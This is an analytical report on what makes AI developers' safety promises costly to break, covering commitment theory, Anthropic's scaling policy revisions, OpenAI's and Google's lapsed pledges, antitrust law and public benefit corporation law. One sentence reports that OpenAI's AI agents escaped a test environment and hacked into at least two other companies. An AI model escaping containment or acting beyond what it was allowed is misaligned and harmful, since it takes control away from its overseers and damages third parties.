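# Staked commitments: what makes AI developers' safety promises costly to break

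## What makes a safety promise costly to break?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models publicly promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities. They also promise to delay a model's release if the tests go badly, and in some cases to stop developing it. Many of these promises are in a safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments, customers and the public have to decide how far they can rely on these frameworks.

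A staked commitment is a promise whose maker loses something specified (money, control, legal protection) by breaking it. Economists and political scientists studied such promises in settings from hiring to nuclear deterrence long before anyone made one about AI, and their ideas apply quite directly to AI.

AI developers tend to promise that if a model has capability X, they will delay it until they have protections Y in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this form of promise in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In his main example, capability X is the ability to coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model would have to stop users from extracting that advice and stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Until it could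 do both, it would neither release nor store the model.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a young company makes that promise when it has few customers and no model near the threshold. Keeping the promise requires no sacrifice that year, and the founders may fully intend to keep it. Three years later the company has a model that crosses the threshold, a rival is weeks from launching something similar, and an early release would bring in $2 billion. The company's interests have changed since it made the promise, and it now has to decide whether to release under the new ones.

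Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that looks best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. The United States had a version of this problem after 1945, when it needed allies and enemies to believe that it would go to war over distant countries. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that in the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could tie its own hands by making it impossible or very damaging to back down later.

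Without some arrangement of that sort, a promise rests on words alone. In *Opportunism and its critics*, Williamson (1993) considered contracts in which both sides simply promise to disclose everything relevant and to cooperate. He remarked that such promises are "easy to make" and borrowed Thomas Hobbes's line that words are too weak to hold people to their covenants.

### What talk can do on its own

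A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by contradicting it later. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages", and argue that such messages aren't always worthless. In their first example, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and only the applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. She gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high and 0 if it is low, and low-ability Sally is happier in the other job. So she tells the truth, and the firm believes her. If low-ability Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, and the firm would learn nothing from her claim.

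An AI developer's interests partly overlap with those of regulators. It would like them to think it careful whether or not it is, but it also wants to avoid a catastrophe. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when interests partly overlap, the better-informed party can communicate only coarsely, by revealing which of several ranges the truth falls in. Talk can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer.

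In a small numerical example in the spirit of their model, a developer knows how dangerous its AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Outsiders want to match their precautions to the danger, but the developer wants precautions 0.1 lower than that. Outsiders can't believe an exact figure, because the developer would understate it, but they can believe a choice between "low" and "high". "Low" covers everything up to 0.7, and outsiders respond with precautions of 0.35, the middle of that range. "High" covers the rest, and they respond with 0.85. A developer at exactly 0.7 wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by switching words. Developers on either side of that line strictly prefer the honest word. If the disagreement grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the dividing line moves up to 1, so every developer says "low" and outsiders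 learn nothing from the word.

For talk about future conduct, Farrell and Rabin say the message should also be "self-committing", meaning that if the listener believes it, the speaker then has a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" meets this requirement when two friends want to eat together. "I will work hard" does not meet it in a joint project where each partner can slack off. In their example, each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, while a slacker paired with a hard worker gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so the promise doesn't change how either behaves. Two AI developers who would both prefer longer testing, but who would each gain by releasing first, are in much the same position.

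However, Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less than game theory predicts, and that experimental subjects in dilemmas of this sort often cooperate when they expect the other player to. It is hard to say how far this applies to a company with investors and changing management, and it would be rash to count on it when $2 billion is at stake.

### Costly signals

A costly signal may be informative where words are not. It is an act that reveals a party's intentions because a party without those intentions would find it too expensive. This difference between the parties matters more than the expense itself. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows why, using a model in which education teaches nothing but can still reveal ability. Able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able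 worker 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After paying for 1.5 units, an able worker is left with 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. A less able worker would be left with only 0.5, so only able workers get the education, and employers can identify them by it.

If education were equally burdensome for both groups, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Many gestures towards AI safety have this defect. A large donation to safety research costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one, and if it wins over regulators, both will make it. An agreement to let outsiders inspect every model before release is a better signal, because a developer that plans to cut corners has more to fear from inspection.

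Spence was writing about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation. An AI developer deals with the same regulators and customers year after year, so a reputation for keeping its word is worth money, and the developer may keep a promise to protect that reputation. This works as long as future business is worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. A company that believes the current race will decide who dominates the market has less reason to care about business after the race.

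Spence's workers bear the cost of their signal up front, while a state that ties its hands, in Schelling's sense, bears a cost only if it backs down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, made this into a general distinction between "sinking costs", as when a leader pays to mobilise troops, and "tying hands", as when a leader makes a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, separated when the signaller bears the cost from whether keeping the promise lets the signaller avoid it, which gives four combinations. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found AI examples of all four.

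| Kind of cost | When the promiser pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover the cost? | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, at least partly | Investment in more interpretable models |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test models |

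Real cases usually mix these types of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. In his experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made people believe a signaller more only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low.

CSET's last example, a public commitment to test models, may not tie a developer's hands. It does so only if some audience will notice a breach and punish the developer for it.

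### Hostages

A more direct way to make a promise credible is to post what economists call a hostage, an asset that one party to a bargain hands over, or exposes to loss, and forfeits if it defaults. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, brought the idea into the study of contracts and observed that credible commitments mostly appear alongside irreversible, specialised investments. One party spends money on something useful only within the relationship and wants protection in case the other leaves. A hostage can also compensate the injured party and signal what sort of partner the giver is, according to *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of the game theory.

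Medieval rulers secured agreements with actual hostages, which didn't always work. In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, as security for an agreement. John used the respite to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could father more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William, who eventually went home.

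The arrangement failed because John valued the hostage less than what he gained by cheating, and because Stephen was unwilling to carry out the threat. A cash deposit partly solves the second problem, since whoever holds a forfeited deposit is usually glad to keep it. But that gives the holder a motive to find a breach where there was none, which is a good reason to have someone else judge. A government might also hold back, as Stephen did, if collecting the money meant crippling a company it regarded as a national asset.

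### The condition for a promise to bind

All of this fits into one inequality. Let G be the gain from breaking the promise, L the loss that the promiser has staked, and p the chance that someone catches the breach and actually imposes that loss. Let R be any loss that follows regardless of whether anyone imposes the penalty, such as staff resigning in disgust. The promise binds when

G < p × L + R

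Suppose the early release is worth $2 billion, R is zero, and the developer has posted a $5 billion bond that it can forfeit if it releases the model before finishing the promised tests. If the chance of forfeiture is 0.5, the expected penalty is $2.5 billion. Breaking the promise then loses the developer $500 million on average, so it has a financial reason to keep it. If the chance falls to 0.2, the expected penalty is only $1 billion, and breaking the promise gains the developer $1 billion on average. The break-even chance is 0.4. At a chance of 0.2, the bond would have to exceed $10 billion to make breaking the promise unprofitable.

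If the bond were replaced with a $1 million fine, the company would lose only 0.05% of its $2 billion gain, even if it were certain to pay. R alone would then have to be worth about $2 billion to hold the company to its promise.

A drop from 0.5 to 0.2 is plausible because p is the product of three chances. Someone has to discover the breach, a judge has to agree that it was one, and someone has to collect. Lowering the chance of success at each step from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces p from about 0.51 to about 0.22.

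The inequality treats the company as a single person, but the executives who choose an early release may collect bonuses for it while shareholders forfeit the bond, much as John Marshal made the decision while William bore the risk. It also assumes that the company can pay. A company that can't pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and a loss beyond its means doesn't deter it any further. A stake can also become too small over time. A $500 million stake with a 0.5 chance of forfeiture is enough when an early release is worth $100 million, but far too little once it is worth $2 billion.

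The inequality does not include sunk costs, such as money a developer has already spent on testing facilities. That money is gone whether or not the developer keeps its promise, so having spent it gives the developer no reason to keep the promise. A bond paid in advance is different because the developer can still get the money back, which makes it a reducible cost in Quek's terms.

### Five tests

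An outsider can learn most of what they need to know about G, L, p and R by asking five questions about any device that puts something at stake behind a safety promise. The later cases in this report all depend on the answers.

1. What does the developer lose? A $5 billion deposit is a loss, and an awkward week in the newspapers may not be.
2. What triggers the loss? "Releasing the model before an outside laboratory finishes these tests" is something that people can check against a calendar, while "releasing the model irresponsibly" is something they can argue about for years.
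3. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred? If the developer's own staff grade the tests, a bad result may never become an official one.
4. Who can enforce the penalty? A contract between a company and its investors gives the public no obvious way to sue, even if the public is what the promise protects.
5. Who can change the terms? If the board can rewrite the policy on Monday and release the model on Tuesday, it has broken nothing.

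It is especially hard to tell whether the trigger has been met in AI. Karnofsky explains that the ideal test of his weapons threshold would give amateurs a model and a laboratory and see whether they could produce and release the weapon, which nobody can do. Developers use substitute tests instead, often just questions about biology and chemistry. A model can look harmless in such a test and then show the ability when someone prompts it differently, or it can look dangerous because it has memorised the answers. A developer can use any gap between the substitute test and the real threshold to dispute a breach, which lowers p.

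The last question concerns the amendment route, meaning the votes or consents by which someone can lawfully weaken or remove a commitment. If amendment is easy, even a device that does well on the other four tests can fail, because the developer can avoid the penalty by changing its promise instead of breaking it.

### The price of binding

A commitment that nobody can revise binds even when its terms turn out to be wrong. Fearon's model includes this drawback. Leaders in it do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands also creates a greater risk of war, since a leader who has made backing down damaging to himself may fight where he would otherwise have given way.

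A safety promise can turn out to be too strict or too lax. Suppose a developer had irrevocably tied its releases to a particular biology test in 2024, when Karnofsky called the field of testing for catastrophic capabilities "a very young one". If the test turned out to reward memorisation, the developer would have to hold back harmless models, including ones that might help doctors or defend computer networks. If the test was too narrow, the developer could release a dangerous model that passed it and forfeit nothing. Karnofsky says that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, which change over time.

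Some flexibility is therefore worth having, but it matters who controls it and how fast changes take effect. A developer could be required to get an outside body's consent before loosening its terms. Alternatively, any loosening could take effect only after a year. A company tempted by a release next month then couldn't weaken its terms in time, but it could still get rid of a bad test eventually. Tightening could take effect at once. However, the outside body may be wrong or may come to share the company's interests, and a year is a long time to be stuck with a mistake in a field that moves this quickly.

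### Changing behaviour or revealing it

A device can satisfy outsiders without changing what the developer does. Two companies might each post the $5 billion bond, with a 0.5 chance of forfeiture and the same $2 billion temptation. At the first, an early release would drive away so many staff and customers that R is $3 billion, so the company would keep its promise even without the bond. The bond usefully shows that this company expects to keep its promise, but it doesn't change the company's behaviour. At the second, R is only $500 million, so the company would release early without the bond but doesn't with it.

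Suppose two companies each promise to wait for safety tests, post a bond and then wait, one because of the bond and the other because it would have waited anyway. To tell them apart, an outside observer needs some idea of what each would have done without the bond, which means knowing how much it stood to gain by breaking its promise and what else was holding it back. If a developer kept a promise when no release was at stake, that is weak evidence that the device behind the promise works.

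The difference also matters when leadership changes. A costly signal is evidence about the managers who chose to send it, and a new chief executive may have other plans. A forfeitable bond still applies to the successor, as long as the successor can't change its terms.

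## What happened to safety promises with nothing staked behind them?

Most safety promises from AI developers have staked only the developer's reputation. How well developers have kept those promises is a baseline for judging bonds, trusts and legal penalties, because a company that keeps its unbacked promises has little need of such measures.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety of their AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, to guard their model weights against theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set no penalty for breaking the promises and no way to monitor progress.

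Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

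The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple came last with 4 (13.3%). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with the government, through agreements that let a US agency test their models. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

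A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company also did something contradictory. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

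It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies selling a model want people to know what it can do. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the September group scored 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. Without a comparison of each company before and after it signed, a high score may reflect things the company would have done anyway.

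The vague wording would have made the promises hard to enforce even if someone had been in charge of enforcing them. Companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams and to advance privacy, and it isn't clear what would count as failing to do either. Two researchers using an agreed rubric disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, and a company's lawyers could have disputed many more.

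### Anthropic's promise to pause

Two months after the first White House signing, Anthropic (2023) published a much more specific promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. If a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously, it would reach ASL-3, and Anthropic would have to protect it much more strongly against theft and misuse.

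The policy's central commitment was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The company also promised to test for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an undated page written for the British government, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP".

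A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. But Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy just by consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board's members.

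The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the promise to pause training until the required security was in place. But a new footnote said that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would also have to admit the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

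The same revision extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In its log of policy updates (2026), Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had been three days late under the old rule. It judged, plausibly, that the delay had done no harm and had produced better tests. Still, the company had missed its own deadline and then doubled the time allowed, and nobody outside it had a say in either.

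In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. That May, the month it first activated ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees capable of such theft didn't much affect the overall risk. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders. He thought stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. After this edit, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

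Anthropic ended that commitment on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The precautions that would keep catastrophic risk low became recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It put its own plans in a separate safety roadmap of "public goals" that were "not hard commitments". It did promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outsiders review the reports in some circumstances. After readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause at all, the company clarified in version 3.1, released in April, that it "remain[s] free" to do so. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

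### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic (2026) and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave overlapping reasons, the first of which was competition. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

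The second reason was that Anthropic had set its thresholds before anyone knew how to measure them or what crossing them would require. The company activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He argues that a developer that paused there would seem to be crying wolf.

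People generally understood the higher levels to require protecting the weights against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. The research organisation RAND had described its own top security standard, which aims to stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to reach the necessary protection in time except to pause, possibly for years, or to restrict the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

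His third reason, which bears directly on how to design a stake, is that Anthropic's own staff decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, knowing that a "yes" at the higher levels could be extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls, but he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also lists this incentive among the company's main justifications for the change.

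In the earlier inequality, a bigger loss L can reduce p, the chance that anyone imposes it, if the developer decides whether the trigger has occurred. Anthropic responded to the pressure by removing the consequence. It could instead have kept the consequence and let someone outside the company make the decision, although that person would have faced the same ambiguous tests.

The old policy did have some effect. Karnofsky believes that without a very similar policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. That work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky has a stake in this account, but it makes sense. Anthropic says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and fear of embarrassment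 may be enough to make a company keep a promise that is easy to keep.

### The critics' answer

Critics objected that a promise was never a commitment if its maker could withdraw it when it became hard to keep. Under Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Anthropic had never really made clear when it would pause, because a pause depended on whether its leaders still thought it was a good idea. He also said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Another commenter said that people had chosen careers based on the promise.

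Karnofsky replied that the policy had always been open to revision and contained escape clauses. But he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that it was a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it.

The escape clauses only partly answer the complaint, because Anthropic invoked neither. The 2023 clause was for an emergency on the scale of an imminent global catastrophe, and the 2024 clause applied when a particular rival had passed, or was about to pass, a particular threshold. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy because it expected a conflict within a few years. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but it added that confidently ruling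 this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold wouldn't by itself have forced a pause, but the difficulty of ruling it out shows that the models were getting close to the upper part of the scale.

Karnofsky and his critics agree more than the tone of their argument suggests. Karnofsky doubts that a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down significantly unilaterally, so he says that admitting this does little harm. His critics also think the old promise had little force, but they fault the company for presenting it as stronger than it was.

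### OpenAI's computing pledge and Google's weapons pledge

Anthropic announced its reversal and gave reasons, but OpenAI's best-known unbacked promise seems to have lapsed without an announcement. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways for people to control AI much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported for Fortune that the team never received it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By the time of his report, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

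This promise was more precise than most because it included a number. But it didn't specify how much computing power the team would get each year, and outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI allocated its chips. It also became easier to keep over time, because OpenAI's total computing power grew quickly and a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 became a smaller share of that total.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote at the time about global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The pledge had helped settle the dispute with staff, but it gave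 them no right to be consulted before Google withdrew it.

### How rivals make promises expensive

Anthropic and Google both pointed to competition. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) modelled that pressure in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* to find out when a voluntary pledge could withstand it. In their model, pairs of developers race through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize. Each can work safely or cut corners, which is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its own winnings. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

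A simplified example shows how the payoffs work. Suppose the prize is worth 100 at the safe pace, and two developers who finish together share it. Cutting corners is 1.5 times as fast, which multiplies a developer's earnings per year by 1.5, but it carries a 50% chance of disaster. Ignoring running costs, the first developer can expect to earn:

| | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
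| **Developer works safely** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 75 | 37.5 |

Each developer earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners and earn 37.5 each, although they would earn 50 each if both worked safely. An unbacked promise to work safely does not change these payoffs.

Suppose both developers sign a pledge, and breaking it carries an expected sanction of X, the p × L of the earlier inequality. If the rival keeps the pledge, breaking it earns 75 − X, so keeping it earns more once X exceeds 25. If the rival breaks the pledge, keeping it earns nothing and breaking it earns 37.5 − X. A sanction of 30 would therefore be enough only if the developers trusted each other. Above 37.5, each has a reason to keep the pledge even if it expects the other to break it.

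The model also shows why it might be better to sanction broken pledges than to punish all corner-cutting. If the chance of disaster is 20% instead of 50%, two developers who both cut corners earn 60 each, more than the 50 they get from working safely. A blanket penalty would then slow useful work, while under a voluntary scheme the developers could decline to sign. Han and colleagues found that sanctioned pledges led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions.

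However, a disaster in this model ruins only the developer that caused it. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, most of the losses would fall on people with no share in the prize, so cutting corners can look good for everyone in the model when it would be terrible for the public. A developer that sincerely puts the risk at 20% also has no reason to sign, and the sanctions apply only to developers that sign. Karnofsky may have companies like that in mind when he says the current race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

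The example also suggests why a developer might make its promise depend on what others do. If the developer had to work safely regardless, a rival could refuse to sign and get 75. If the promise lapsed whenever a rival refused, the rival would get only 37.5 by refusing, less than the 50 it would get by signing and keeping its word.

### Promising to slow down if others do

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains conditional promises like these. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay development and deployment until it can. It also promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If a single competitor adopts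 a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

These terms are easier to keep than the 2023 promise, but they may never apply. The condition about competitors must hold for every one of them, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release Anthropic. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of producing the necessary evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds. The board can still amend these promises, as it amended the earlier ones.

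A more reliable way to check on rivals would help, and in July 2026 many of the people building AI systems asked for one in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported on the statement for Fortune the day after its publication, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the number of signatories as 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The AI education company SmarterX reported that both companies backed the statement.

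Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. His statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, which led it to pause training for a time.

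The signatories asked for tools to slow AI down but did not promise to slow down themselves. By itself, the statement therefore has nothing staked behind it, though it may still be informative, since senior people had little obvious commercial reason to invite controls on their own work. If governments built a trustworthy way to see who was training what, Anthropic would find it harder to claim it didn't know what precautions its rivals were taking, and its rivals would find it harder to use Anthropic as an excuse.

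### Would an agreed pause be legal?

Developers could instead sign a contract with each other to pause. In the United States, this might violate the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back new products looks much like an agreement to limit output, which the law is partly meant to prevent. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers all pause related work when any of their models failed a safety test, and singled out antitrust law as an obstacle.

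A safety motive might not be a strong defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Judges ask whether an agreement harms competition, and may not excuse it on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers who defended a pause by saying that racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

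This leaves room for narrower agreements. Courts are often more tolerant of shared technical standards than of limits on output, so an agreement on common tests would probably be legally safer than a fixed moratorium. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. "Pacing the Frontier" was a joint request to Washington, which carried little legal risk because competitors are generally free to lobby together for a law that would restrain them all.

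A company that announces its own conditional policy, as Anthropic did, also faces less legal risk than one that signs a pact, although public announcements carry some risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only major rival to stop competing on price. An offer to delay a dangerous model is very different from that, but a cautious lawyer might still want to review it before the company makes it public.

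### What the reversals cost

A promise with nothing formally staked on it can still bind a developer if R, the loss that follows without anyone imposing a penalty, is large enough. None of these cases allows a good estimate of R. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 7% the day after it dropped the weapons pledge. But Alphabet had also just reported disappointing cloud revenue and plans to spend $75 billion in a year, which are more likely explanations. Anthropic was still private in February 2026, so it had no public share price.

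OpenAI suffered most clearly by losing people. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power, and he went to work for Anthropic. Losing a leading researcher to a rival is a real setback, but he had wider disagreements with OpenAI's leaders and might have left even if the company had provided the computing power.

For Anthropic, the visible damage was mostly to its standing among people who follow AI safety closely. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treated the reversal as a question of trust and examined whether the company had broken its promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting advanced AI, wrote in a comment that circulated with the essay that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in the policy. These critics may influence whom Anthropic can hire, but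 they complained about misplaced trust and careers, not cancelled contracts.

Breaking such a promise may also harm others. Karnofsky expects that when a company abandons one just as it starts to constrain the company, safety policies and safety advocates in general lose credibility. Regulators may then trust a developer that has kept its word less because a competitor broke its promise. The company that reversed course bears only a share of that damage, so its own R is smaller than the harm it causes.

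Karnofsky argued against waiting until the last possible moment to revise the policy, because a change made then could send a much worse signal than a principled revision made earlier. He may be right about the signal, but a company that can amend its promise whenever it likes can also choose to do so before any dangerous model is waiting for release, when doing so would hurt its reputation least.

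## Does public benefit corporation status oblige a developer to put safety first?

Anthropic's board could rewrite its safety policy without asking stockholders, but it has less freedom to change the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a Delaware company files with the state. The certificate makes Anthropic a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. OpenAI's business became a PBC in October 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI began as one under Nevada law. Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed shares or plan to, according to the law firm Weil.

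### What the statute asks of directors

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company's certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the stockholders as such. Anthropic's 2021 certificate gave its purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gives the purpose as responsible development "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither version mentions safety, though "responsible" presumably covers it.

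Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute doesn't rank these interests. A developer whose model could help someone start a pandemic materially affects almost everyone, but its board may still decide that the case for a profitable release is stronger.

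The company must also report to its stockholders, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted the benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

### Who can sue

The public can't sue over how directors balance these interests, even though it is the supposed beneficiary. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by an AI model might have a claim under other laws, but not on the ground that the directors struck the wrong balance.

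Only stockholders can bring that claim, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares, or shares worth $2 million if that is less and the company is listed on a national exchange. Plaintiffs would therefore need a $2 billion stake in a private developer worth $100 billion, but only one share in every 500,000 of a listed developer worth $1 trillion. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made such a suit much more feasible, because a few worried investors could pool enough shares to bring one. But a casebook on the H2O platform points out that Delaware sets no minimum holding for stockholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company.

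The plaintiffs would then have to get past a safe harbour, which protects directors if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board learns that a new model failed a test for biological weapons risk, discusses the danger, and releases the model anyway to earn $2 billion. The decision was informed. The directors may own a great deal of stock, but the statute doesn't treat that alone as a conflict of interest. And because the company gets $2 billion, it would be hard to argue that no sensible person would approve. A court would probably dismiss the suit.

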